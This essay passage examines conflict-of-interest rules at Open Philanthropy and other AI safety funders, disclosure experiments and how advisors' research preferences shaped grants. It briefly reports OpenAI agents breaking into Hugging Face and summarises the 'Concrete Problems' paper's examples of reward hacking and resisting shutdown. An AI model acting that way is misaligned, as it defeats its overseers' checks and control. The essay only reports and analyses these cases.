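In September 2016, Open Philanthropy stopped treating in-depth write-ups of its grants as the default. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and two months later it dropped GiveWell's practice of publicly disclosing conflicts of interest.

Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives two reasons for the change. The staff had come to think differently about what was important to share publicly, and some disclosures "seemed to unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and grantees". They left a few old disclosures in place, either because people had already discussed the ties in public or because readers needed the disclosures to understand the basic case for a grant. They might still publish new ones if doing so would help other donors.

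Privacy is a serious reason to end public disclosure. Researchers who apply for grants have not agreed to let the funder describe their friendships online, and romantic relationships are even more sensitive. In 2015 Open Philanthropy reduced this problem by leaving out most applicants' names, but that works only in a round with dozens of winners. On a page about one professor's grant, readers would know that "a friend of the investigator" meant the professor.

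But Open Philanthropy could have protected most of that privacy and still disclosed conflicts in general terms. It could have written, for example, that the investigator had a close personal tie to the grantee and that a colleague without one had reviewed the case. Readers would have learned how Open Philanthropy handled the conflict without learning the exact relationship.

GiveWell continued to publish its list, and in 2025 it still considered even relatively unimportant ties worth disclosing. It has more reason to disclose than Open Philanthropy did, because it asks the public for donations, while Open Philanthropy was mainly spending one couple's fortune. But Open Philanthropy hoped other donors would learn from its grants, and those donors had as much use for the information as GiveWell's donors did.

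There is little public evidence that embarrassment prompted the change, although it came five months after the OpenAI announcement, which had drawn criticism partly because of the ties it disclosed. Open Philanthropy kept the OpenAI disclosure, probably the most awkward it had published, but deleting it would have achieved little once critics had quoted it.

### What the deletions did to the record

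Open Philanthropy's remaining conflict-of-interest disclosures are not a representative sample, because staff chose which to keep partly by whether people had already discussed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 early grant pages had a disclosure and that staff deleted 36 of those. A researcher counting disclosures today would find ties in 4% of the grants instead of 40%. If critics had written about all four remaining disclosures, she might also conclude that every tie had caused a controversy, when most had drawn no comment.

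A missing disclosure is even harder to interpret. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of nearly $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute. Beckstead had investigated the grant. In 2015, Open Philanthropy had disclosed that he used to work at the institute, was still a research associate there, and had social ties with many of its staff. The surviving copy of the 2017 page has no such disclosure, and it is unclear whether staff deleted one or never wrote one.

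The omission matters here because Open Philanthropy presented much of the case for the grant as Beckstead's personal opinion. He considered Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of the risks to date, and thought the institute's researchers had impressive breadth. Open Philanthropy also published some frank criticism, for instance that junior researchers worked without much supervision. But someone who read only that page would probably not realize that Beckstead was praising his former employer.

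The larger grant to MIRI came two months after the August 2017 policy change, so Open Philanthropy's silence about any ties between MIRI and the enthusiastic reviewer is hardly evidence that there were none. Under the old practice, it would have been weak evidence.

### The internal procedure

In 2017 Open Philanthropy said only that grant investigators had to report relevant relationships internally and that decision-makers considered these before approving a grant. By 2025 it had published a fuller summary of its conflict of interest policy. The summary's examples of conflicts included a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee and one who investigates a grant to a friend.

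Under this policy, each investigator keeps a list of ties that might come up in their area of grantmaking and updates it at least once a year. The list should include family, romantic partners, close friends, previous employers, anyone who supports them financially, and professional mentors and mentees. The legal team reviews the list, consults leadership, and draws up a shorter list of "material conflicts" and the steps the investigator must take to address each one.

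The mildest remedy is to tell the other people who will approve the grant about the conflict. The legal team can also require an independent reviewer to evaluate the proposal, or take the investigator off the case. It chooses a remedy based on how strong the tie is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether anyone else suitable can do the review. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator has to make sure their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy.

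If an investigator's former doctoral supervisor applies for a grant, she should already have listed him as a mentor, perhaps years earlier, and the legal team may already have decided that a colleague must evaluate anything he submits. This is better than disclosure alone because someone other than the investigator chooses the remedy, and can do so before anyone becomes attached to a particular proposal. Staff also have a reason to be open, since Open Philanthropy promises never to hold excessive disclosure against them but may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue.

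The procedure is probably weakest in fields with few specialists. If the legal team considers who else could review a grant, it may accept a milder remedy in the same fields where specialists are most likely to know each other. For example, if Cotra had been closely tied to an applicant in 2023, no colleague with the same job could have taken over. An outside reviewer could have helped, as in the MIRI review, but someone would still have had to choose the reviewer and interpret the assessment.

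Under the standard process that Open Philanthropy has described, the investigator reviews the draft of a grant page and approves it for publication. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it may also let an investigator with a conflict of interest influence the public account of the grant, unless the legal team has removed them from the case.

Some critics complained that Open Philanthropy, unlike several other large foundations, did not require conflicted staff to withdraw from decisions. They based this on the 2017 policy, which mentioned only disclosure. According to the later summary, the legal team can require recusal, but no particular tie triggers it automatically. An investigator whose husband ran the applicant organisation would almost certainly have to withdraw, but Open Philanthropy has not publicly committed to requiring it. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Disclosure of Affiliations*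 shows that a funder can require both recusal and publication.

One critic wanted to prohibit grants to any organisation where a staff member's partner was involved, even if the staff member had no part in the decision. In AI safety, such a ban could cut a good research group off from its largest possible funder because of one employee's relationship. Automatically recusing staff from decisions involving their partners or close family would remove most of the danger and keep such groups eligible for grants.

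Open Philanthropy did not include figures in its summary, such as how many conflicts the legal team had judged material or how often an investigator had withdrawn. Annual totals would not identify anyone, and they would help outsiders judge how common recusal is.

### Whether outside advisors are covered

The policy applies to "team members", with extra duties for grant investigators, but several of the conflicts in the early AI safety grants involved technical advisors. If Steinhardt had been a staff member investigating Liang's grant under these rules, he would have had to list Liang as a mentor. It is not clear that an outside advisor would have had to do the same.

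Advisors on contract may count as team members, since Open Philanthropy has described its staff as people it has typically "employed or contracted". A friend who reads proposals unpaid probably would not. That distinction would be strange, because an unpaid advisor can influence a decision just as much as a paid one. Open Philanthropy could clarify this in a few words, as Margaret A. Cargill Philanthropies does in its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, which expressly covers advisors appointed by the board.

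Grant investigators may ask advisors about their ties anyway. Beckstead's team clearly knew about Christiano's work with MIRI and planned around it. But that depended on the investigator's good sense, and one new to the field might not have known whom to ask about.

GiveWell discloses the ties of its outside advisors as well as its staff. The chief executive of Malaria Consortium, one of its top charities, sits on its Research Council, and GiveWell's researchers regularly talk with him, sometimes about possible grants. Another council member wrote the proposal for a $1.3 million grant to a Yale research group he had founded, and was GiveWell's main contact for it. Both advise a funder and also seek its money, much as Steinhardt appears to have done. GiveWell often says whether such advisors took part in its internal discussions, which the early AI safety disclosures leave out.

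### What experiments have found about disclosure

Open Philanthropy replaced public disclosure with disclosure to colleagues, so it matters whether people who learn of a conflict can correct for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by having Carnegie Mellon University students guess the value of jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accuracy. Another student, the advisor, could examine the jar more closely and then suggested a value.

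In one version the advisor earned more when the guess was accurate, so the advisor had no conflict of interest. In the other two the advisor earned more when the guess was high, and the researchers told the guesser this in only one. The approximate averages were as follows.

| What the advisor earned money for | Advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
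| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Students who knew about the conflict were more sceptical, guessing about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 for those who did not know. But the advisors had raised their advice by about $4, which more than cancelled the extra scepticism, so disclosure increased the advisors' earnings and reduced the guessers' earnings.

The researchers suggested two explanations for the advisors' behaviour. An advisor may exaggerate because he expects the listener to discount his advice, or he may feel that exaggerating is less bad once the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, a 2011 follow-up by the same researchers, found that people corrected for biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. This supports using an independent reviewer, one of Open Philanthropy's remedies, because approvers with a second evaluation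 don't have to guess how far to discount the first.

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) had people choose between two lotteries with advice from someone who stood to gain if they picked the worse one. People who learned of this conflict trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it, apparently because refusing now meant openly denying the advisor a benefit. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party, or when people could choose in private. Under Open Philanthropy's procedure, the investigator must make sure the approvers, who may be colleagues the investigator sees every week, know about a conflict. The legal team could easily send the notice instead.

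In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisors who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. AI researchers cannot easily avoid knowing one another, but they can decline some conflicts, such as a seat on a grantee's board, and the prospect of public disclosure might encourage them to do so.

The other study comes closer to grant review. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with more than 800 reviewers at a medical journal. Only some of the reviewers received the authors' conflict of interest statements with the manuscripts. The two groups' average quality ratings differed by only about 0.04 on a scale from one to five. The reviewers may have failed to correct for the conflicts, or the conflicts may not have made the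 manuscripts any worse. The trial could not distinguish between these explanations because there was no true quality score to compare with the ratings.

A funder has the same difficulty deciding how far to discount its advisors' opinions. In the coin experiment, the researchers could calculate how far each person should have discounted the advice because they knew what was in the jar. Nobody knows how much of Amodei's or Christiano's opinion of OpenAI, if any, came from working there, so a reader of the OpenAI announcement could discount their opinions far too much as easily as too little.

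Caution is also warranted because the students in the coin experiment were strangers playing for small sums, with one obvious incentive and little reputation to lose. A technical advisor who oversold a friend's proposal might lose the funder's trust for years, and would often have mixed motives, including a sincere wish for the field to succeed.

The coin experiment also resembled internal disclosure more than a public grant page. The advisor knew that the person making the decision would learn of the conflict, and could exaggerate in response. The public usually reads a grant page after the decision, when it is too late for an advisor to exaggerate to the decision-makers. So in 2017 Open Philanthropy dropped public disclosure, which this experiment gives less reason to distrust, and relied instead on internal disclosure, which is closer to what backfired in the laboratory. The experiments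 suggest that telling the other approvers about a conflict is a poor remedy on its own. They don't show that the internal system makes bias worse, since that system also allows for recusal and independent review.

### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

Most of the procedure has survived the organization's change of name. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, as of June 2026, investigators still list the same kinds of ties and update them every year. The legal team now "recommends mitigation measures" instead of listing material conflicts. The new wording sounds a little softer, but the measures can still include requiring an investigator to withdraw.

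Coefficient Giving now defines grant investigators as everyone "investigating or recommending grants". Read literally, this could include outside advisors, since the two who reviewed Liang's proposal recommended it to Dewey. But the policy as a whole still applies only to team members, so it's unclear whether outside advisors count.

A new part of the policy discourages staff from serving on nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, because directors owe an organisation loyalty and confidentiality, which may conflict with their duties to Coefficient Giving. The policy allows board service under certain conditions, but encourages staff to consider attending as observers or giving detailed feedback instead. Under this policy, Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board would have needed special justification. As an observer, he might have learned nearly as much, but he would have had no vote.

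Anthropic is now the most obvious source of conflicts. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky. Some of Coefficient Giving's staff worked for him for years, and those who consider him a close friend or mentor should list him if their grants might affect Anthropic. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants in public databases, with exceptions for safety, so outsiders can often see who received money. They have to work out the relationships themselves because the staff's lists are not published.

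Karnofsky has disclosed more about his own position than his former employer's rules would require it to publish. When readers raised the matter, he edited an essay to state that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic. He also added her OpenAI shares, which he said he should have mentioned at the start. He declined to give the amount, saying that readers didn't need it to understand his position. He also said he hadn't meant to claim that the conflict wasn't affecting his views. That is unusually candid for an interested party, but readers still have to decide how far to discount his opinions.

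Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, though not through Open Philanthropy. The public rules on personal investments forbid staff to trade in companies on a restricted list or to use confidential information, but they don't explain how the organisation should handle its main donor's interest in an AI company.

This matters more now that Anthropic's employees may become major donors. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that people expect Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the fortunes that planned share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI would create. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the organization was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he didn't think it had the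 same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between the two companies. He also said he had basically no idea how much money might come, because the prospective donors at Anthropic were a collection of individuals.

If a large part of Coefficient Giving's future income depends on people who own Anthropic shares, the organisation itself has a conflict of interest whenever a grant could hurt the company, even if Berger is right that few of his staff care which company wins. Such a grant might go to a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI labs, or to one that tests Anthropic's models and publishes the failures. Replacing the grant's investigator would not help much, because the new one would work for the same organisation and rely on the same donors. An outside reviewer would help, provided that Coefficient Giving did not also fund the reviewer's work.

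Such a reviewer may be hard to find. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation it had helped to start. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, brought in Redwood to help analyse how OpenAI's agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face. Redwood's connection to Coefficient Giving was public, so OpenAI could consider it before choosing Redwood, and OpenAI evidently didn't regard the funding as disqualifying.

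## How other funders treated reviewers with ties to applicants

Other funders of AI safety research had to find reviewers in the same small field as Open Philanthropy, and they handled reviewers' ties to applicants quite differently. The Future of Life Institute kept its reviewers anonymous. The Long-Term Future Fund, which spent donations from people who wanted experts to choose grants for them, named its decision-makers and publicly debated when they should withdraw from a decision. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his giving, each reviewer directs a share of the money, so one reviewer's withdrawal usually hurts an applicant less than it would on a committee that votes.

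### The Future of Life Institute's anonymous panel

In its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the Future of Life Institute promised applicants confidential expert review "similar to that employed by all major U.S. scientific funding agencies". Applicants for research projects first sent a 300- to 500-word summary, a rough budget and a CV, which a panel screened. According to *AI grant results* (2015), by the end of March the institute had received about 300 applications asking for about $100 million in total, and had invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and a panel of scientists ranked them. The institute chose 37 winning teams, about one in eight of the original applicants and about half of those in the second round.

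The institute did not name its reviewers. Its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) described those in the first round as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, with some from industry. Anonymity is normal in academic review and protects junior researchers who want to criticise senior ones, but it also keeps applicants from objecting to a rival and outsiders from noticing that a reviewer is a winner's friend. A clear rule on ties therefore matters more when reviewers are anonymous. The institute set out no such rule in either document, though it may have had one it did not publish. It also invited applicants to suggest reviewers, which helps to find specialists but lets applicants put forward their friends.

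Most public information about ties to applicants in this competition comes from Open Philanthropy. Amodei helped its staff review the first-round applications, and Christiano, who published a paper with him the following year, led one of the winning projects. Neither funder has said publicly whether Amodei recused himself from reviewing that proposal, or how well the two men knew each other in 2015. They also haven't said whether Dewey, who helped run the competition, recused himself from considering the five applicants connected with his employer, the Future of Humanity Institute.

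The Future of Life Institute also had a conflict of interest, because it was judging proposals while hoping Open Philanthropy would help pay for them. Before the second round, it polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and thought significantly fewer were very strong than the estimate had implied. They attributed this and some later communication problems to an inherent tension in the institute's position, since it had reason to point out weak proposals as a partner and to praise them as a fundraiser. Recusing individual reviewers would not have helped. Open Philanthropy could correct for the tension because the institute shared all the proposals and the panel's written reports, which the public never saw.

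### What a federal agency wrote down

At least one federal agency was much more specific about ties. In 2008, CSREES, then a research funding agency within the US Department of Agriculture, treated reviewers as conflicted if they had worked or published with the applicant in the past three years. Reviewers were also conflicted if they worked at the applicant's institution, had worked there in the past 12 months, or were being considered for a job there. The list also covered consulting and financial arrangements from the past three years, close relatives, partners, close friends, and any other relationship that a reasonable person familiar with it could think would affect the reviewer's judgement.

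When a proposal came up for discussion, any panellist with a conflict left the room. The rules applied to everyone involved in the review, including the agency's staff and experts who read only a proposal or two. They would clearly have covered an unpaid outside advisor, whereas Open Philanthropy's published policy does not make clear whether it covers such advisors.

Such rules are easier to apply in a large field. If one soil scientist leaves the room, the panel can probably find another who understands the proposal.

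### The Long-Term Future Fund reverses its defaults

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017. In December 2020, according to *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything*, five volunteers recommended its grants: Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal. Nick Beckstead was one of two advisors. Toner had managed Open Philanthropy's grantmaking process and Beckstead still worked there, so an applicant whom Open Philanthropy turned down might encounter some of the same people at the fund.

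In February 2020 a member of the fund posted a draft conflict-of-interest policy under the title *Request for Feedback*. The drafter expected a significant fraction of grants to go to people the members already knew, so wanted members to recuse themselves rarely and disclose a lot. Under the draft, being an applicant's close relative, or their romantic partner at the time or within the past year, was grounds for recusal. Sharing a house with an applicant was not, but if the member kept their vote and the grant went ahead, the fund would have to make the tie public.

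The draft was unusually precise about friendship and joint work. Members had to disclose any close friendship, defined as roughly four hours a month together over the past year, and any past or current work together on a project with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of their time. These thresholds are easier to apply than the term "close friend", which two honest people can interpret very differently.

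The fund did not generally plan to publish recusals or the reasons for them. Donors might therefore learn that one member lived with a grantee but not that another was married to one, since the spouse would normally have had no vote on the grant.

Another draft policy, covering all the funds under the Centre for Effective Altruism, was stricter about employers. Members could not propose a grant to an organisation that employed them, had employed them in the past 12 months or had them on its board. They also could not take part in the decision unless they were arguing against the grant. The exception makes sense because an employee who opposes a grant to her own employer is arguing against her own interest and probably has relevant knowledge, though she may also be motivated by a grudge.

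Several readers thought the draft was too lax. One wanted recusal for close friends and current collaborators. Another argued that Open Philanthropy was a poor model, since its few donors could ask staff about private details, while the fund's donors had only what it published. A third thought recusal would have very little downside, since the other members could still vote and the recused member could still tell them about the applicant.

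The drafter replied that usually only one or two members understood a project well enough to assess it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. All the members were part-time, and together they could spend at most about an hour on each grant. If the one expert withdrew, the grant would probably fail because nobody would argue for it, or the others would approve it on the expert's word. Their votes would then look like independent judgements, even though they had mostly just trusted a conflicted colleague.

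This second possibility is the best argument against recusal in the exchange, because it means recusal can hide an expert's influence without reducing it. But the problem comes largely from the one-hour limit. A fund that made fewer grants, or paid an outsider to study the difficult ones, would have had a real second opinion. The drafter's own remedy was to collect more references for such grants and give less weight to the conflicted member's vote.

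The drafter also worried that recusal would punish applicants for working with funders, and gave the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which Open Philanthropy had funded. The drafter believed that Open Philanthropy's staff had worked on projects that grew into the centre, that some of them later took jobs there, and that they knew more than anyone else about whether to fund it. This was partly guesswork about another organisation. The example also gives a reason for recusal, because someone who has spent months building a project and may soon work for it knows a great deal about it but also has about as strong a reason as anyone to want it funded.

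EA Funds, which ran the fund, later adopted an internal policy that reversed both of the draft's defaults. Managers would normally withdraw from discussing and voting on a grant if they lived with the applicant or had a close friendship or working relationship with them, but they no longer had to disclose any of this publicly. A manager who withdrew also gave up access to the document in which colleagues evaluated the grant, so that those colleagues could write freely, though they could still ask the manager for information or an opinion.

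The policy had an exception for very small fields, which EA Funds illustrated with an AI safety example in which an applicant lives with the only manager who understands the research area. EA Funds would first try to pass the application to another good funder. If none had time, it would discuss the conflict carefully, perhaps involve its executive director or trustees, and might still make the grant. That order is sensible, but because managers did not have to report conflicts publicly, donors could not tell how often the exception was used.

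### Removing a budget instead of a vote

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funders choose the reviewers, called recommenders, separately for each round. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall. In one $9.6 million round, software then had the recommenders take turns allocating $1,000 to whatever each thought most valuable. The funders decided how much money each recommender could direct. They also keep the final say, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

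In the same round, recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and then voted on each one. Those with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but stayed out of the rest of the discussion and could not direct money to that applicant.

This hurts applicants less than recusal from a committee does. Suppose four of six recommenders like a research group, but one of the four works for it. If a grant needs four votes, recusal leaves the group with three, and it gets nothing. If each recommender controls a budget, the group loses one possible donor, and the other three may well make up the difference. The system still fails an applicant whose only supporter has a conflict, which is quite likely when few people understand the work.

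The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve recommenders in its 2025 round, six on a main track and three each on tracks for fairness and freedom. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of them, and the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were both on the main track in 2025. That track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, but the freedom track recommended $1,561,000. MIRI's total was the third largest in the announcement, though most of it depended on MIRI raising matching donations.

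These figures are consistent with Bourgon and Soares abstaining and recommenders elsewhere making up the difference, but also with the rest of the main track being lukewarm about MIRI. The fund listed neither the recommenders' employers nor any recusals, so readers can spot the conflict only if they already know who runs MIRI, and even then they cannot confirm that the two abstained.

Abstaining also doesn't remove the whole conflict. Suppose another recommender has $1 million and likes MIRI and a second group equally. If Soares pays for everything the second group needs, the other recommender has more left for MIRI. Soares could therefore help MIRI, his own organisation, without giving it any money. There is no sign that anyone did this, and a recommender would have to guess other people's preferences quite well to gain much. But the possibility is a reason to publish each recommender's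 choices, a decision the fund leaves to the recommenders.

The fund's recommenders can publicly disown a recommendation. In 2025, at least one did so for Zig Zag Technology and at least two did so for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. Open Philanthropy's advisors had no comparable way to make their disagreement with a grant public.

### Lightcone Commons in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the fund's managers wrote that the current managers would oversee up to three quarters of the remaining money and distribute it mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka had started. The platform uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm, in which evaluators rank projects and each funder decides whose rankings to follow. The first round was expected to give away $15 million to $25 million from funders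 including Tallinn and Moskovitz.

Habryka was therefore on both sides of the arrangement, as the founder of the platform and one of the people expected to allocate the fund's money through it. Lightcone normally charges 3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators, and it waived both fees on the fund's contribution to avoid any perception of a conflict. Together, the fees would be $50,000 on $1 million. The waiver left another interest in place, because the contribution also enlarged the platform's first round, which helps a new project establish itself even if it collects no fee. The managers still had a decent reason for the choice, because donors had trusted their judgement and they could keep using it as evaluators.

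The rest of the money was to go to the Transformative AI Fund, the successor at EA Funds, as a seed grant. The manager who announced the closure planned to advise the new fund. An advisor to a new organisation was again involved in deciding to fund it, but this time donors could read about the overlap in the announcement.

The two successors also differ in who reviews applications. The Long-Term Future Fund had relied mostly on people whose main work was the kind it funded, and Lightcone Commons keeps some of them as evaluators. The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Full-time grantmakers are less likely to share an employer or a paper with an applicant. But the departing manager doubted that the job was a good way to develop deep views about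 the field. If that is right, full-time staff will need technical advisors, much as Open Philanthropy did in 2015.

### An employee and a doctoral student

Two ties in Open Philanthropy's early grants are good test cases for these rules. Amodei and Christiano worked for OpenAI when it received a $30 million grant, and Steinhardt appears to have been Liang's doctoral student when Liang applied.

| Rule | Advisor works for the applicant | Advisor's doctoral supervisor applies |
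|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | No published rule | No published rule |
| CSREES, 2008 | Leaves the room | Leaves the room if at the same university or a recent co-author |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 drafts | May only argue against the grant | Discloses the tie, may still vote |
| EA Funds, later internal policy | Withdraws by default | Withdraws by default |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Almost certainly cannot fund the applicant, may answer questions | The other recommenders vote on it |

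The written rules are nearly the same for an applicant's employee, so an advisor at OpenAI could have explained the lab's work to a funder but not helped to decide on the grant. The rules for an applicant's student differ. Under the 2020 drafts, Steinhardt could have told his colleagues about his tie to Liang and still voted, while CSREES would have excluded him, without needing a special rule for supervisors, if he was still at Stanford or had recently published with Liang.

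Its three-year limit gives a stranger result for Steinhardt's own grant at the end of 2019. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote with Amodei, Christiano and Olah, was published in June 2016, so that paper alone would no longer have stopped any of them from reviewing him. A fixed limit is attractive because anyone can check a date, but it doesn't show whether former co-authors have become close friends or haven't spoken since. The agency's clause on close friends would cover a friendship only if the reviewer was honest about it.

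### Ten reviewers, seven with ties

Suppose only ten people are competent to judge a proposal, and seven of them have worked, studied or lived with the applicant. Strict recusal leaves three possible reviewers. If the funder wants two reviews and each person independently has a 50% chance of agreeing to do one, recusal lowers the chance of getting both reviews from about 99% to 50%.

Ignoring ties is no better. If the funder picks two of the ten reviewers at random, the chance that neither has a tie is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7%.

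The harder question is whether the seven would do more harm than good. Suppose that each reviewer scores the proposal out of 100 and that honest scores scatter around its true merit with a standard deviation of 10 points. A tie adds a further *b* points. Statisticians often measure accuracy by the average squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily. For the mean score of the three reviewers without ties, it is 100 ÷ 3, or about 33. For the mean of all ten, it is

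10 + (0.7 × *b*)²

because ten scores average out more of the scatter but carry seven tenths of the bias. The two are equal when *b* is about 7. If friendship adds less than 7 points, the funder judges this proposal more accurately by keeping everyone, and if it adds more, strict recusal is better.

That favours leniency, but a funder also has to compare applicants. Suppose a second applicant has an equally good proposal but has met none of the ten reviewers. If ties add 5 points, keeping all ten reviewers gives the more accurate score for the first applicant, but it also puts that applicant 3.5 points ahead of the second. When only one in eight applicants wins, as in 2015, that gap could easily decide who does. The calculation also assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes, and seven reviewers who have shared labs and houses with the first applicant may well share that applicant's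 blind spots.

The best compromise is probably for the three to do the scoring and for the seven to answer their technical questions in writing. EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both allowed something close to this. It still uses most of what the seven know, and the three can check a written answer more easily than a friend's general enthusiasm. It takes more time than the Long-Term Future Fund's members had, but the extra time would have been easy to justify for a grant the size of OpenAI's.

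The number ten depends partly on the question, because far more people can check a proof than can judge whether the theorem would make AI safer. The Future of Life Institute found enough experts to screen about 300 applications within a month in 2015, when hardly anyone worked on AI safety full-time.

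## Whether the advisors' research preferences shaped what was funded

Even a reviewer who has never met an applicant has views on which problems and methods are worth pursuing, and recusal does not address these research preferences. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors in 2016 all had backgrounds in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and in 2017 one critic worried that this had given the funder a blind spot.

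The worry is easier to test as the claim that Open Philanthropy would have funded work on different problems with different advisors. A resemblance between the advisors' research preferences and the grants is not enough to show this, because the staff might have made the same grants without consulting anyone.

### Three routes from a preference to a grant

An advisor may persuade a funder to turn down a proposal. This kind of influence leaves the best evidence because it involves both an application and a rejection. In 2016, Open Philanthropy declined to give MIRI $1.5 million a year, partly because its advisors doubted the relevance of Agent Foundations.

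An advisor can also influence what is funded by helping to write the list of research areas before anyone applies. If a funder advertises grants for testing image classifiers, few logicians will apply, so the funder will rarely have to reject one.

Researchers may also change their plans to suit what they think a funder likes. Suppose a doctoral student reads that a major funder has strong reservations about MIRI's mathematics and chooses a different thesis topic. Her decision involves no rejection and appears in no database. Such signalling could easily have a larger effect than rejecting applications, and outsiders have almost no way to measure it.

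MIRI's plans show why it is hard to tell whether the advisors' preferences shaped what was funded. In May 2016 MIRI announced that it would spend a significant fraction of its time on the safety of systems developed from then-current machine learning, alongside Agent Foundations. Open Philanthropy counted this among its reasons to think MIRI's research might improve, and wrote that it might come to rate the new agenda more highly than the old one. Others seeking grants could read this assessment. But MIRI announced the change before Open Philanthropy decided on the grant, and it had a reason unrelated to money, which was that if advanced AI arrived soon, developers would probably build it with methods similar to those already in use.

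### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The clearest evidence of what the advisors preferred is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which all four wrote with John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. The group chose five problems that they thought researchers could start experimenting on immediately, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

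| Problem | How the cleaning robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward for finding no mess, so it switches off its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | It cannot ask people about every object, so it throws out somebody's phone |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
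| Distributional shift | It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Their treatment of side effects illustrates the style. An engineer could subtract points from a robot's reward according to how much the room has changed from its starting state, but the robot would then resist every change, including a person moving a chair. A better baseline is the state the room would have reached if the robot had done nothing. This baseline is less helpful once the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing may then be the most harmful choice.

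They also considered penalising "empowerment", a measure of how much information an agent's actions carry about its future. A robot whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses has just one bit of empowerment, so the penalty would be tiny despite the huge possible harm. Anyone with a simulator could test penalties like these and see how they fail.

Amodei and colleagues thought it was usually most productive to discuss accidents as practical problems with modern machine learning, and worried that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative. Olah (2016) called it "essential to ground concerns in real machine learning research" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post announcing their paper. Agent Foundations instead starts with what an ideal reasoner would do if computing power were no obstacle, and works towards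 practice. So at around the time the four advised Open Philanthropy on the relevance of MIRI's theorems, they were also co-authoring a rather different account of what research is relevant.

The advisors did not object to everything associated with MIRI. Their paper discussed how to keep a system from blocking attempts to shut it down, a problem MIRI had also worked on. Open Philanthropy's staff reported that the advisors consistently found this topic more promising than Agent Foundations.

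The paper also influenced people who never applied to Open Philanthropy. Eight years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still described the original list as a commonly cited taxonomy, though it compared three of the problems with real cases and found that the existing frameworks missed important aspects of them. The paper's wider influence makes the advisors' effect on grants harder to isolate. If many students proposed work on robustness in 2018, some of them had probably read the paper, which would have existed even if Open Philanthropy had never asked its authors for advice.

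### An advisor's example of good research

One of the advisors who reviewed MIRI's papers was more specific, and said they would rather see research like an improvement on Q-learning, a standard way to train a system by estimating how much reward each action will bring.

Q-learning values a situation by the highest of its estimates for the available actions, which makes it too optimistic. If ten actions are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. Double Q-learning chooses an action with one set of estimates and values it with another, so an overestimate in the first set no longer inflates the value. Researchers had already applied this to modern systems and improved their performance. The advisor thought that similar optimism in a reasoning system could turn into overconfidence, and called the fix an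 example of what good research in this area should look like by default.

Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus effort. But he replied that the existing machine learning community was well placed to do such work, so he expected MIRI to add more by working on problems that community was unlikely to prioritise. The advisor was comparing the merits of the research, while Soares was partly considering which work needed charitable funding. A funder that asks its advisors only which work is most promising may end up paying for research that industry would have done anyway.

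### Dewey's doubts about MIRI's agenda

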